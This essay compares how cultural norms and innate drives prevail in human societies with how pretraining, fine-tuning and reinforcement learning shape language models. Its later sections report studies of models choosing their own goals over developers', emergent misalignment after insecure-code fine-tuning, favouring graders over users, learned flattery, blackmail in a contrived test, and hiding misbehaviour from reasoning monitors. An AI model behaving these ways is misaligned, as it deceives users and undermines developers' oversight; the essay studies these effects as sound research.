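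Having a small family counts as opposition, and eating chili is roughly neutral. A Tibetan monk's celibacy is probably opposition for him, but it could be neutral or even enhancement for his parents. So the classification works only if it specifies whose fitness it refers to.

Durham (1991) argues in *Coevolution* that cultures change mainly as people choose customs or impose them on others. Imposition would let harmful customs last when the people who decide are not the ones harmed. In five of the table's fourteen rows (minor marriage, the kamikaze, monks, foot binding and genital cutting), parents or officers largely decided for someone else.

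Durham criticized Boyd and Richerson for leaving out this kind of power (Cofnas, 2018, *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*). Their models mostly describe people who copy voluntarily. With foot binding, mothers copied other mothers and then forced the practice on their daughters. A model of copying could describe how the custom spread among mothers, but its spread wouldn't show that the girls had accepted it.

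### The price of cheap information

Even people who choose freely can adopt a harmful custom. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that no individual is clever enough to work out everything they need to survive. For example, some varieties of manioc, a starchy root, release cyanide unless the cook processes them thoroughly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the symptoms of poisoning appear long after the meal, and the bitterness disappears before the root is safe, so a cook who relied on taste would stop processing it too soon.

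Copying everything is better than checking everything when:

share of customs that are harmful × harm from each < cost of checking one custom

Suppose 5% of customs are harmful, each harmful custom does 10 units of harm, and checking a custom takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm. Copying without checking does an average of 0.5 units of harm per custom, so people do better to copy than to check everything, and they keep the harmful 5%. They would do better still by checking only the customs that are easy to check. Richerson and Boyd's argument therefore predicts that harmful customs will last longest where the harm is hard to see.

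Durham's study of cannibalism supports this. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat dead relatives at funerals, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. Symptoms usually appeared years later, which made the disease hard to connect with the funeral.

Foot binding fits the argument less well, because the pain was obvious from the first day. Parents couldn't easily check whether an unbound daughter would find a husband, so the argument explains their false belief that she wouldn't better than it explains why they tolerated the pain. People can choose small families without being mistaken about anything, because most aren't trying to have as many descendants as possible.

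People may also copy others without considering the drawbacks. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked a Mapuche farmer in Chile why his neighbors planted only winter wheat, the farmer said it was their custom.

### Internalized norms and easy ideas

If most people internalize norms to an intermediate degree, as in Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, compliance should fall when enforcement stops, but not to zero. Conformity in Asch's experiments roughly followed this pattern. The simulations also produced only a few extreme self-sacrificers, which fits the rarity of voluntary martyrs. But *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that the model assumes people can already learn norms by reinforcement. Internalization is therefore partly a product of individual learning, even when the two later conflict.

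*How we learn social norms* suggests that people may store a norm as a personal value, as what the majority does, or as a default for uncertain situations. If so, people who move abroad should keep a norm they stored as a value, but change one they stored as the majority's behavior if their new neighbors behave differently. Muslim abstinence in England looks more like a value, and fasting in pregnancy more like the majority's behavior.

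Groups can also choose how much to rely on internalization. *The whip and the Bible* (Dutta, 2021) treats internalization as an investment that turns some members into "acolytes", who behave well without incentives, and leaves the rest as "opportunists". Religious families can make this investment throughout a childhood. Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years and relied heavily on enforcement, which may be one reason it changed desires so little.

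The anthropologist Dan Sperber predicts that culture will drift toward what people find easy to remember and reconstruct. Someone who tastes a new lentil dish recreates it from the cooking they already know instead of copying each step of the recipe. Ideas that suit people's minds should therefore recur, while difficult ones should need support from books, schools or rituals. Consistent with this, table manners based on disgust have survived, and lifelong celibacy has needed monasteries to maintain it.

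Foot binding is harder to explain this way, since it was painful and took years of work. Sperber's theory also allows for outside influences, such as an engineering problem with only a few good solutions. Expectations about marriage might count as such an influence. But if any lasting pressure counts, the theory can explain almost any custom after the fact.

### Four rules and their exceptions

None of these theories predicts the whole table, but some narrower rules do better. In most cases, norms changed behavior more readily than feelings. People fasted while hungry, married without attraction and flew while afraid. The main exception is chili, which people learn to enjoy, and moral vegetarians who come to find meat disgusting may be another. Opinions follow the rule less closely. Many of the Somali students wanted to abolish genital cutting but still planned it for their daughters, so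 their attitudes had changed before their behavior.

Norms also seem to prevail more often when another drive supports them. Shame and loyalty to friends helped to get pilots into their planes, and mothers bound their daughters' feet partly because they cared about the girls' future. But nearly every norm draws on the desire for approval, which leaves few unsupported norms for comparison. The closest comparison comes from Asch's experiments, where conformity fell when people could answer privately, which removed most of the fear of disapproval. Support from another drive isn't always enough, though. Minor marriage drew on parents' desire for grandchildren and children's dependence on their parents, and it still failed once the children could earn their own living.

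Personal experience usually prevails when feedback is quick, personal and safe to act on. Young people in Taiwan knew how they felt about their intended spouses but could act on it only after they found work outside the family. A girl with bound feet also got immediate feedback, but it made no difference because she couldn't remove the bindings safely. False advice in card games is an exception, because experience didn't prevail even though the players' losses were quick, personal and safe to act on. The rule may also need to require clear feedback, which those games didn't give. That condition was suggested by the exception, so it needs testing on new cases.

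Customs that people keep because they expect others to keep them can end quickly, as foot binding did. Genital cutting has declined gradually in some places and hardly at all in others, possibly because families differ too much for a single tipping point. Minor marriage also declined quickly, but for a different reason, so a quick end doesn't prove that expectations kept a custom going. Forecasting a collapse would require knowing how much each family's choice depends on what other families do.

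### Why no influence always ranks first

Neither norms nor innate dispositions always prevail. The norm of minor marriage did not make the couples attracted to each other, yet some people enjoy the burn of chili despite an innate aversion to it. Whether people rely more on their own judgment or on social information also varies, since they discount strangers' estimates but keep following false advice in games.

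Part of the reason is that several weak influences can outweigh one strong influence. *Modelling social norms* describes a formula by Sergey Gavrilets in which people weigh material rewards against their own norms, others' disapproval, others' behavior and the wishes of an authority. In a simplified version, each influence favors some act and has a weight, and the person chooses the weighted average:

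act = sum of (weight × favored act) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose a person's behavior is a weighted average on a scale from 0 (eating normally) to 1 (fasting completely). Hunger has a weight of 4 toward 0. The person's own norm, others' disapproval and others' example have weights of 2, 3 and 1 toward 1. The average is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, closer to fasting than to eating, although hunger is the strongest single influence. If the person is alone and the two social weights drop to zero, the average is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. For someone whose own norm has a weight of 8, the average would be 0.75 in company and about 0.67 alone.

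A person's norms can also change over time. In the model from *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021), people's attitudes move toward what they already do, what others do and what an authority promotes. The model predicts that a group's average behavior will, in the long run, depend largely on the balance between material rewards and the authority's values. So a ranking that is correct for a person this year could be wrong for them in ten years. The authority also may not act in that person's interests. *Authority matters* notes that norms often serve society as a whole or its powerful members at the individual's expense.

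### The norms that left no record

The table also makes norms look stronger than they are, because researchers are drawn to surprising cases where a norm overrides a drive, and norms that fail immediately leave few records. Suppose societies try 1,000 norms that oppose a strong drive, and only 100 last. If historians write about half of the survivors and 1% of the failures, they will describe 50 successes and 9 failures. A reader would conclude that about 85% of such norms last, when only 10% do.

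Communities make this worse by remembering martyrs better than they remember believers who gave in. Henrich argues in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* that extreme acts such as martyrdom also influence what other people learn.

Some norms are known to have failed, such as the early bans on foot binding. Gavrilets says in an announcement from NIMBioS, a mathematical biology institute, that attempts to borrow institutions from another country often "fail miserably". But nobody has a complete list of failed norms, so we can't use the number of wins in the table to estimate how often norms prevail.

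Comparisons within a case are more reliable. The link between a bride's age at adoption and her later fertility doesn't depend on how many other marriage customs researchers left out. To estimate how often norms succeed, researchers could follow every new rule that a sample of schools, churches or governments introduced in a given year, including rules that people ignored from the start.

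## What later training changes in language models, and what it leaves

Researchers can train several copies of a language model and vary only one part of the training, which they can't do with a child's upbringing. This avoids the self-selection that makes many of the human cases hard to judge. In some of these experiments, what a model learned early survived later training. In others, a small amount of later training changed the model's behavior well beyond the task it was trained on.

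### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, a model reads text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then pays a penalty that depends on the token that actually came next:

penalty = −log(probability of the actual next token)

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens or more produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. Many developers end this training with a shorter stage on higher-quality text, called midtraining.

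Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on example conversations that contain good answers. The penalty for prediction errors is the same as in pretraining. Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers where a person or another model has picked the better one. Some developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the raters would. Others train the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

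In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a reward model or a program that checks whether a solution is correct. One common method has the model answer each question several times and compares the scores:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

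Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning and preference training change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Post-training is therefore not a filter over an unchanged base model, as people sometimes picture it, and developers can't simply remove it.

### Stories about AI that outlast post-training

Pretraining text includes a lot about AI, from research papers to films about murderous computers. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether this text affects how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed. For other models they added documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced temptations and either behaved well or misbehaved. Some models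 got such documents only near the end of pretraining.

The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals. Choosing the AI's own goals counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend.

All the models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after this training. The last two columns differ only in the prompt's description of the model.

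| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training, "AI assistant" | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 41 | 34 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Good behavior added in midtraining | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Good behavior added at the very end | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Misbehavior added throughout | 51 | 27 | 21 |
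| Misbehavior added in midtraining | 67 | 47 | 42 |
| Misbehavior added at the very end | 74 | 48 | 43 |

Post-training brought the models closer together but left large differences. The gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained throughout on examples of good behavior was 36 percentage points before post-training and 29 points afterward with the plain "AI assistant" prompt.

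Documents added at the very end had the largest effect on the base models, although the models trained this way got only about a tenth as many documents as those that got them throughout. But post-training also undid more of this effect, narrowing the gap between the two models that got their documents at the very end from 73 points to 33.

After post-training, the model exposed to misbehavior throughout did surprisingly better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that extensive early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, early exposure can have a lasting effect that is the opposite of what its content would suggest.

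These results probably overstate how much of pretraining's effect would survive a determined effort to remove it. Post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the questions were about behavior such as deception and seeking power. The similarity between the situations in the added documents and those in the questions can't fully explain the effect. Good examples throughout pretraining also cut the base model's misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on 1,503 further questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Long fictional stories about kindly AI companions helped much less, perhaps because little of each story was about a difficult decision.

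### Values that reward models inherit

Developers use reward models to train other models to respond in ways people prefer. A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may reflect more than its raters' preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word in its vocabulary.

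Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The base models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

The companies that made these reward models used different data and methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference pairs. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. Alibaba's Qwen, a third family of models, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though they used a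 method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't dangerous. But the result matters because reward models score other models' outputs during later training. If a reward model has kept a bias from its own pretraining, reinforcement learning will push the model being trained toward that bias, and its rising scores will look like progress.

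### A pull back toward pretraining

Post-training may also wear off. Ji and colleagues' *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes what it calls elasticity. When further training disturbs a model, the model tends to lose what it learned in post-training and keep what it learned in pretraining. The paper measures this by how well the model can compress each set of data, which is another way of measuring how well it predicts it. The change is inversely related to the amount of data:

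change in fit ∝ 1 ÷ size of the dataset

Tice and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion for fine-tuning on conversations. If a disturbance damaged the model's fit to each dataset in exact inverse proportion to the dataset's size, the fit to the conversations would suffer nearly 140 times as much as the fit to the earlier text. The pull back toward pretrained behavior was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

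The theory depends on an assumption about how training data is distributed, and the experiments didn't follow models through all of pretraining and post-training. The quantity of data also can't be the only factor, because Tice's models responded strongly to a small amount of text at the very end of pretraining.

The evidence of persistence inside the models is weaker. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) compared the final layer of weights in two small models before and after post-training. In one, clusters of offensive vocabulary from pretraining remained. But a model can keep offensive words in its weights and hardly ever use them, so this is weak evidence about behavior.

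### Small amounts of training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, none of which mentioned the flaws. Afterward the model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The same code didn't have this effect when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

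This fine-tuning clearly overrode some of the model's earlier post-training, but it is less clear that it overrode pretraining. The pretraining data presumably included many stories about malicious AI, and 6,000 pieces of code couldn't have taught the model to talk like one. More likely, the model learned this kind of behavior in pretraining, and the fine-tuning made it much more common. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining a model on stories of well-behaved AI didn't make it harder to corrupt.

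A model can also pick up traits from example answers that look harmless. Developers often fine-tune one model on examples written by another, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned on examples but had not undergone reinforcement learning. It was often confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a very contrived test. Filtering out bad examples worked poorly. For some small sets of prompts, dropping them from the training data left both traits in place, but having a different teacher answer them removed both. The traits therefore seem to come from something about how the teacher writes, though Engels and Nanda don't know which examples carry it.

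### Reinforcement learning and the grader

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do whatever its grader scores highly, even when users want something else. This is hard to test, because a grader and a user usually prefer the same answer. Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two preferences in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They then fine-tuned each version on made-up documents in which the grader and the users prefer different things, such as different ways of writing a loop in a program.

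The models often wrote what the grader supposedly preferred, and on some coding and alignment tasks, versions from later in the reinforcement learning run did so more often. Every version had the same pretraining, so the extra reinforcement learning probably caused the increase. Models the researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in their grading also became much more sensitive to the documents about graders, which suggests that the test measures what it is supposed to.

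The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The study was a project for a training course. Olmo 3 also presumably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results may be right.

### How an unrewarded trait can spread

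Biologists have long known that selecting for one trait can change others. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, they also developed floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation George Price published in 1970 for biological evolution also describes reinforcement learning:

change in average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* × Δ*s*]

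Here *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, and *ω* is the output's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov, is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The second term is the average effect of changes in an output's own trait score. For a trait that depends only on the text, such as flattery, this term is zero because the same text always gets the same score.

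Suppose 10% of a model's outputs flatter the user, and each round of training gives those outputs 1.2 times as much weight as the others. The average weight is (0.1 × 1.2) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.02, so *ω* is 1.2 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.176, for the flattering outputs. With *s* = 1 for flattery and 0 for everything else, the covariance is:

(0.1 × 1.176) − 0.1 ≈ 0.018

Flattery therefore rises from 10% to 11.8% in one round. Each further round multiplies the odds by 1.2, so after *n* rounds:

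odds = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 1.2<sup>*n*</sup>

After ten rounds the odds are 0.69, so about 41% of outputs are flattering. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward flattery itself, as long as flattering answers tend to be better in some way that it does reward. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting point.

| Rounds | Starts at 10% | Starts at 0.1% | Starts at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
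| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 41% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 81% | 4% | 0% |
| 30 | 96% | 19% | 0% |
| 40 | 99% | 60% | 0% |

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion weights that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When the suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, the trained models were almost unaffected by them. This makes sense because a model that can't solve a problem has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so copying increases its expected reward only if the suggestions are right more often than that. The equation's estimate of the total change was within about 3 percentage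 points of the measured change.

That accuracy is less impressive because calculating *ω* requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and can't forecast a training run without further assumptions. Developers can still use it during training to help find out which unrewarded traits are growing.

### What the base model must already contain

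In the example, a trait that starts at zero never appears, since 1.2 times zero is zero. Real language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so the practical limit is whether the model ever produces the behavior during training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it answers each question eight times, only about 1 group of eight in 1,250 contains a correct answer, and the model learns nothing from the others. If fine-tuning on examples first raises the success rate to 1 in 100, about 1 group in 13 contains a correct answer.

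There is a lot of evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behavior more common. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) controlled models' pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated the models' outputs on patterns already in that data. Changing the data changed which patterns became dominant.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes a related finding by Yue and colleagues. Models trained with reinforcement learning do much better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models often catch up if they get enough attempts. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

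1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate from 2% to 80%, which would make the model far more useful without giving it any solution it couldn't already produce.

But reinforcement learning can do more than repeat complete solutions. Yuan and colleagues taught models two operations separately, without showing them how to apply one to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the operations. For example, a model that knows how to double a number and how to add three might learn to do both in order. The skill of combining operations carried over to new settings.

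Qu attributes the conflicting results to differences in what the models could already do. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them common. If it has every necessary skill but rarely combines them correctly, reinforcement learning may or may not succeed. If it lacks one of the skills, it probably needs more examples first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps made reinforcement learning work. The tasks were artificial, and the separate skills that a real problem requires are much harder to list.

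So a base model can limit later training even when later training determines what the finished model usually does.

### Head starts and varied training

The table on flattery also shows why some early differences last and others don't. A trait that starts at 0.1% needs about 26 more rounds to reach any given level than one that starts at 10%. Pretraining that makes a trait rare therefore delays it, and whether the difference lasts depends on how long and how consistently later training favors the trait. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the same two factors, selection and a pattern's initial likelihood, to predict what a model will do. Geodesic, the research group behind Tice's experiments, calls one consequence "rich-get-richer" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. A common behavior appears in more of the model's practice answers, so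 it has more chances to earn a reward.

Developers can also make a head start permanent by penalizing a model for moving too far from where it began. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the best trade-off between this penalty and the reward:

new probability = old probability × e<sup>*β* × reward</sup> ÷ *Z*

*β* is larger when the penalty is weaker, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 1%, earns one point more than every alternative, and *β* is 3. Its odds rise about twentyfold, which brings its probability to 17%. More training won't raise it further, because the added penalty would outweigh the added reward. An answer with the same advantage that started at 50% would end up at 95%.

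The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare habits that earn rewards on one kind of task with a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. The general strategy earns rewards on every kind of task, so it gains more from varied training. Even if it starts out very rare, it can become dominant when the tasks are varied enough.

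Suppose, for example, that a useful habit is 100 times as common as the general strategy at first, and each round of training multiplies the weight of whichever applies by 1.2. After 40 rounds on one kind of task, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 100 times as common. If the 40 rounds are instead split evenly among four kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit grows for only ten rounds, by a factor of about 6, while the general strategy grows for all 40, by a factor of about 1,470. The general strategy is then more than twice as common as the habit on each kind of task. This assumes that the strategy carries over perfectly from one kind of task to another, which may not happen in real models.

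Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) has since introduced a more general framework, developed with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. If the simple model in *Physics of RL* is right, more varied training at OpenAI might be why later versions of o3 sided more with the grader while Olmo 3 didn't. But o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle this. A better test would be to train two copies of one base model for equally long, one on a narrow set of tasks and the other on a varied set, and then give both copies the documents about graders and users.

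## Using the human patterns to forecast which training stage prevails

Using the human cases to forecast anything about language models requires first deciding which stage of training corresponds to genes, which to culture and which to personal experience. Writers disagree about this mapping, and changing it can reverse the forecast.

### Rival mappings

Samuel Hammond, on his blog Second Best, describes millions of years of evolution as "pre-training" and social learning as "post-training". He uses these AI terms to describe people and makes no forecast about models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy instead uses evolution to describe AI. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

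The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that evolution passes on a way of learning more than knowledge itself. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, whereas a model's weights specify every connection in its network. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks that pretraining supplies both knowledge and a general ability to solve problems, and that models might do better with less of the knowledge.

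Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, suggests a different mapping, in which children first imitate their elders and later learn from their own results. His example, taken from Henrich, is Arctic seal hunting, which is too complicated for anyone to work out alone. In this mapping, pretraining is like absorbing a culture, and reinforcement learning is like personal experience. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, disagrees. He thinks infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that imitation is a small addition. If he is right, language models learn in roughly the opposite order to children.

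Pretraining may also mix the evolved and cultural inheritances. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that the text people write already reflects their evolved morality, so a model absorbs some of that morality along with the culture. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) finds a counterpart to evolution outside training, in how developers choose which models to build on and which to drop.

The forecast depends on which human influence each training stage is compared to, as minor marriage shows. Young people in Taiwan refused their intended spouses once they could earn their own living, so their aversion to the match prevailed over their parents' custom when the pressure eased. If pretraining is like evolution, it corresponds to the aversion and post-training to the custom, so a model should drift back toward its pretrained behavior once developers stop rewarding the new behavior. If pretraining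 is like culture, it corresponds to the custom and reinforcement learning to the aversion, so what the model learned from rewards should last. The human case can't settle which comparison is right, because the aversion came from both an innate readiness and years of living together.

### How five forecasts have done

| Forecast for models | Human pattern | Mapping it needs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
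| Later training changes outputs more than underlying tendencies | Norms changed acts more than feelings | Pretraining as genes | Mostly supported |
| Early exposure matters most, and more of it matters more | Girls adopted before age three | Pretraining as childhood | Dose supported, early window contradicted |
| Frequent, direct reward beats instruction | Quick, clear results beat advice | Reinforcement learning as experience | Untested |
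| What is never tried is never learned | Lifelong food taboos | Reinforcement learning as experience | Supported only if "never" is literal |
| A behavior collapses once enough others drop it | Foot binding | None for a single model | Untested in training |

Traces of pretraining survived post-training in the experiments on stories about AI and on reward models, which supports the first forecast. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, though the earlier training in their study was fine-tuning, not pretraining. They trained copies of a model in several stages to answer survey questions as most Democrats or most Republicans do. Some copies learned one party's answers first and the other's later, and these were much easier to switch back. After three stages, further training on the opposite party's answers flipped 62 to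 83% of their answers, but only 25 to 28% of the answers of copies that had stayed on one side. However, instructing the switched copies to give the other party's answers flipped only 6%, so the earlier preference mainly affected retraining.

The amount of early exposure matters, but models don't seem to have a special early window like the first three years of life in minor marriage, since Tice and colleagues got much the same result when they added good examples late in training. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights, is the closest thing in a model to a maturing brain. Developers choose it, and Tice and colleagues reset it for midtraining, so if a model did have a sensitive period, its developers might have created it through the learning rates they chose.

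Nobody seems to have tested reward against instruction. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, point out that telling a model to refuse something amounts to a prohibition only if the model then never does it. They also cite an experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under enough pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping, much as Asch's participants agreed aloud without being convinced. But that experiment didn't compare reward with instruction. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of an instruction depends on earlier training, though not all of that training used rewards. After two training stages, an instruction to switch flipped 58% of answers from copies of the model with no party preference, but only 2 to 14% from copies that had favored the same party throughout.

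*SAGE* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning alone can't reach an output with zero probability. In practice, it may also fail when an output is possible but rare. Liu and colleagues found that some copies favored one party so strongly that reinforcement learning couldn't bring them back to an even balance, whatever mix of answers it rewarded, probably because nearly all their attempts picked the same option and so earned the same reward.

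Reinforcement learning can reduce the range of things a model tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that it raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), it can also strengthen a wrong answer that the base model already favors. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes how a poor method that sometimes reaches the right answer can receive enough reward to displace a better method that the base model rarely uses.

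But early failure doesn't mean that a model can't learn something. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems on which all eight of a model's initial attempts failed. During training, the share with at least one success rose to about 65%. Some of these successes may have been luck, because a model with a 5% chance per attempt still fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time:

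0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.66

Average accuracy on these problems also reached about 49%, however, which luck is unlikely to explain.

Foot binding collapsed because each family's choice depended on what other families did. A single model in training has no peers to respond to, so the last forecast makes sense only for a population of models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, in which developers copy successful models, train others on their outputs and abandon unsuccessful ones. Training on another model's outputs can spread traits. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's answers to math and general knowledge questions, the small models picked up its opinions too.

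In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups of interacting language models can settle on a shared name for something, and that a committed minority can get the whole group to switch to another name. This was a real tipping point, but it happened in conversation and didn't change the models' weights. Brennan and colleagues' simulations include a different kind of collapse, which doesn't depend on what copies of an agent expect of one another. If every copy puts its task above a rule of conduct, all the copies disappear the first time the environment rewards only good conduct.

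### A forecast without the human cases

A simpler forecast uses only the amount of training data, how recent it is, how strong the reward or other signal is, and how often the model produces the behavior. A rough version is:

pull of a stage = amount of training × strength of signal × share retained

For reinforcement learning, the amount includes only attempts in which the behavior appears, so there is no pull toward a behavior the model never tries. Suppose pretraining provides 1,000 examples of one behavior, each with a strength of 1, and later training provides 100 examples of a conflicting behavior, each with a strength of 2. The later pull is 200, compared with 1,000 from pretraining, so pretraining prevails only if the model retains more than a fifth of what it learned then.

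Experiments by Brennan and colleagues show how much retention can affect which stage prevails. The researchers trained small neural networks to choose between completing a task and following a rule. In the relevant situations, the first stage rewarded only following the rule, and the second rewarded only completing the task. Each network was exposed to each situation about 139 times in the first stage. One kind of network learned to predict which choice would earn a reward. When its training kept replaying its whole history, it broke the rule only 12% of the time after 21 exposures in the second stage. Without replay, it broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four exposures.

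The result with replay is close to what simple counting would predict:

chance of breaking the rule = (second-stage exposures + 1) ÷ (all exposures + 2)

After 139 first-stage and 21 second-stage exposures, this gives a chance of violation of 22 ÷ 162, or about 14%. The chance reaches one half only after 139 second-stage exposures, but the first violation typically comes after about 14, because small chances add up. Brennan and colleagues call the first stage "socialization", but they calculate these numbers without any evidence about human societies. They acknowledge that language models may not work the same way.

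*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows why the strength of the signal matters. Fine-tuning quickly changed models' expressed opinions on subjects such as immigration. Ordinary preference training afterward usually changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Preference training could change them when the researchers used pairs of answers that clearly differed in values.

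On the forecasts that researchers have tested, the simpler approach does at least as well as the human patterns, and it does better on timing because it gives weight to recent training. But it fails on two results that the human patterns don't predict either. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of fine-tuning on an even mix of answers removed a party preference, while preference training on an even mix left it largely in place. The amount of data can't explain that difference. Tice and colleagues found that a model with misbehavior added throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what the simpler approach predicts.

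The experiments on false advice do help with the forecast, because the advice lasted by biasing how people judged their own results. In reinforcement learning, the training program applies the score directly, without the model interpreting it. But a biased reward model, like those Christian and colleagues tested, could have a similar effect. This suggests that an early bias should last longer if the grader has the same bias. Researchers could test this by training identical copies of a model with different graders.

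### Where people and models differ

People have a bodily reward system that is partly separate from what they learn. Hunger came back every day of Ramadan, whatever the person believed about fasting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values. If so, nothing in a model corresponds to hunger, and a preference may survive post-training only because the training didn't remove it.

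Norms also don't change a person's genes, so each new child in a Mexican village starts out disliking chili. Post-training, by contrast, changes the base model itself, so developers can return to the original only if they saved a copy.

Children encounter innate drives, other people's rules and the results of their own actions all at once, while developers train models in stages. Liu and colleagues found that reversing the order of two stages changed how strongly a model favored one group's opinions. Finally, people live among others who keep enforcing norms, while a grader enforces rules on a model during training but usually not afterward, and a model that breaks them doesn't get a bad reputation among other models.

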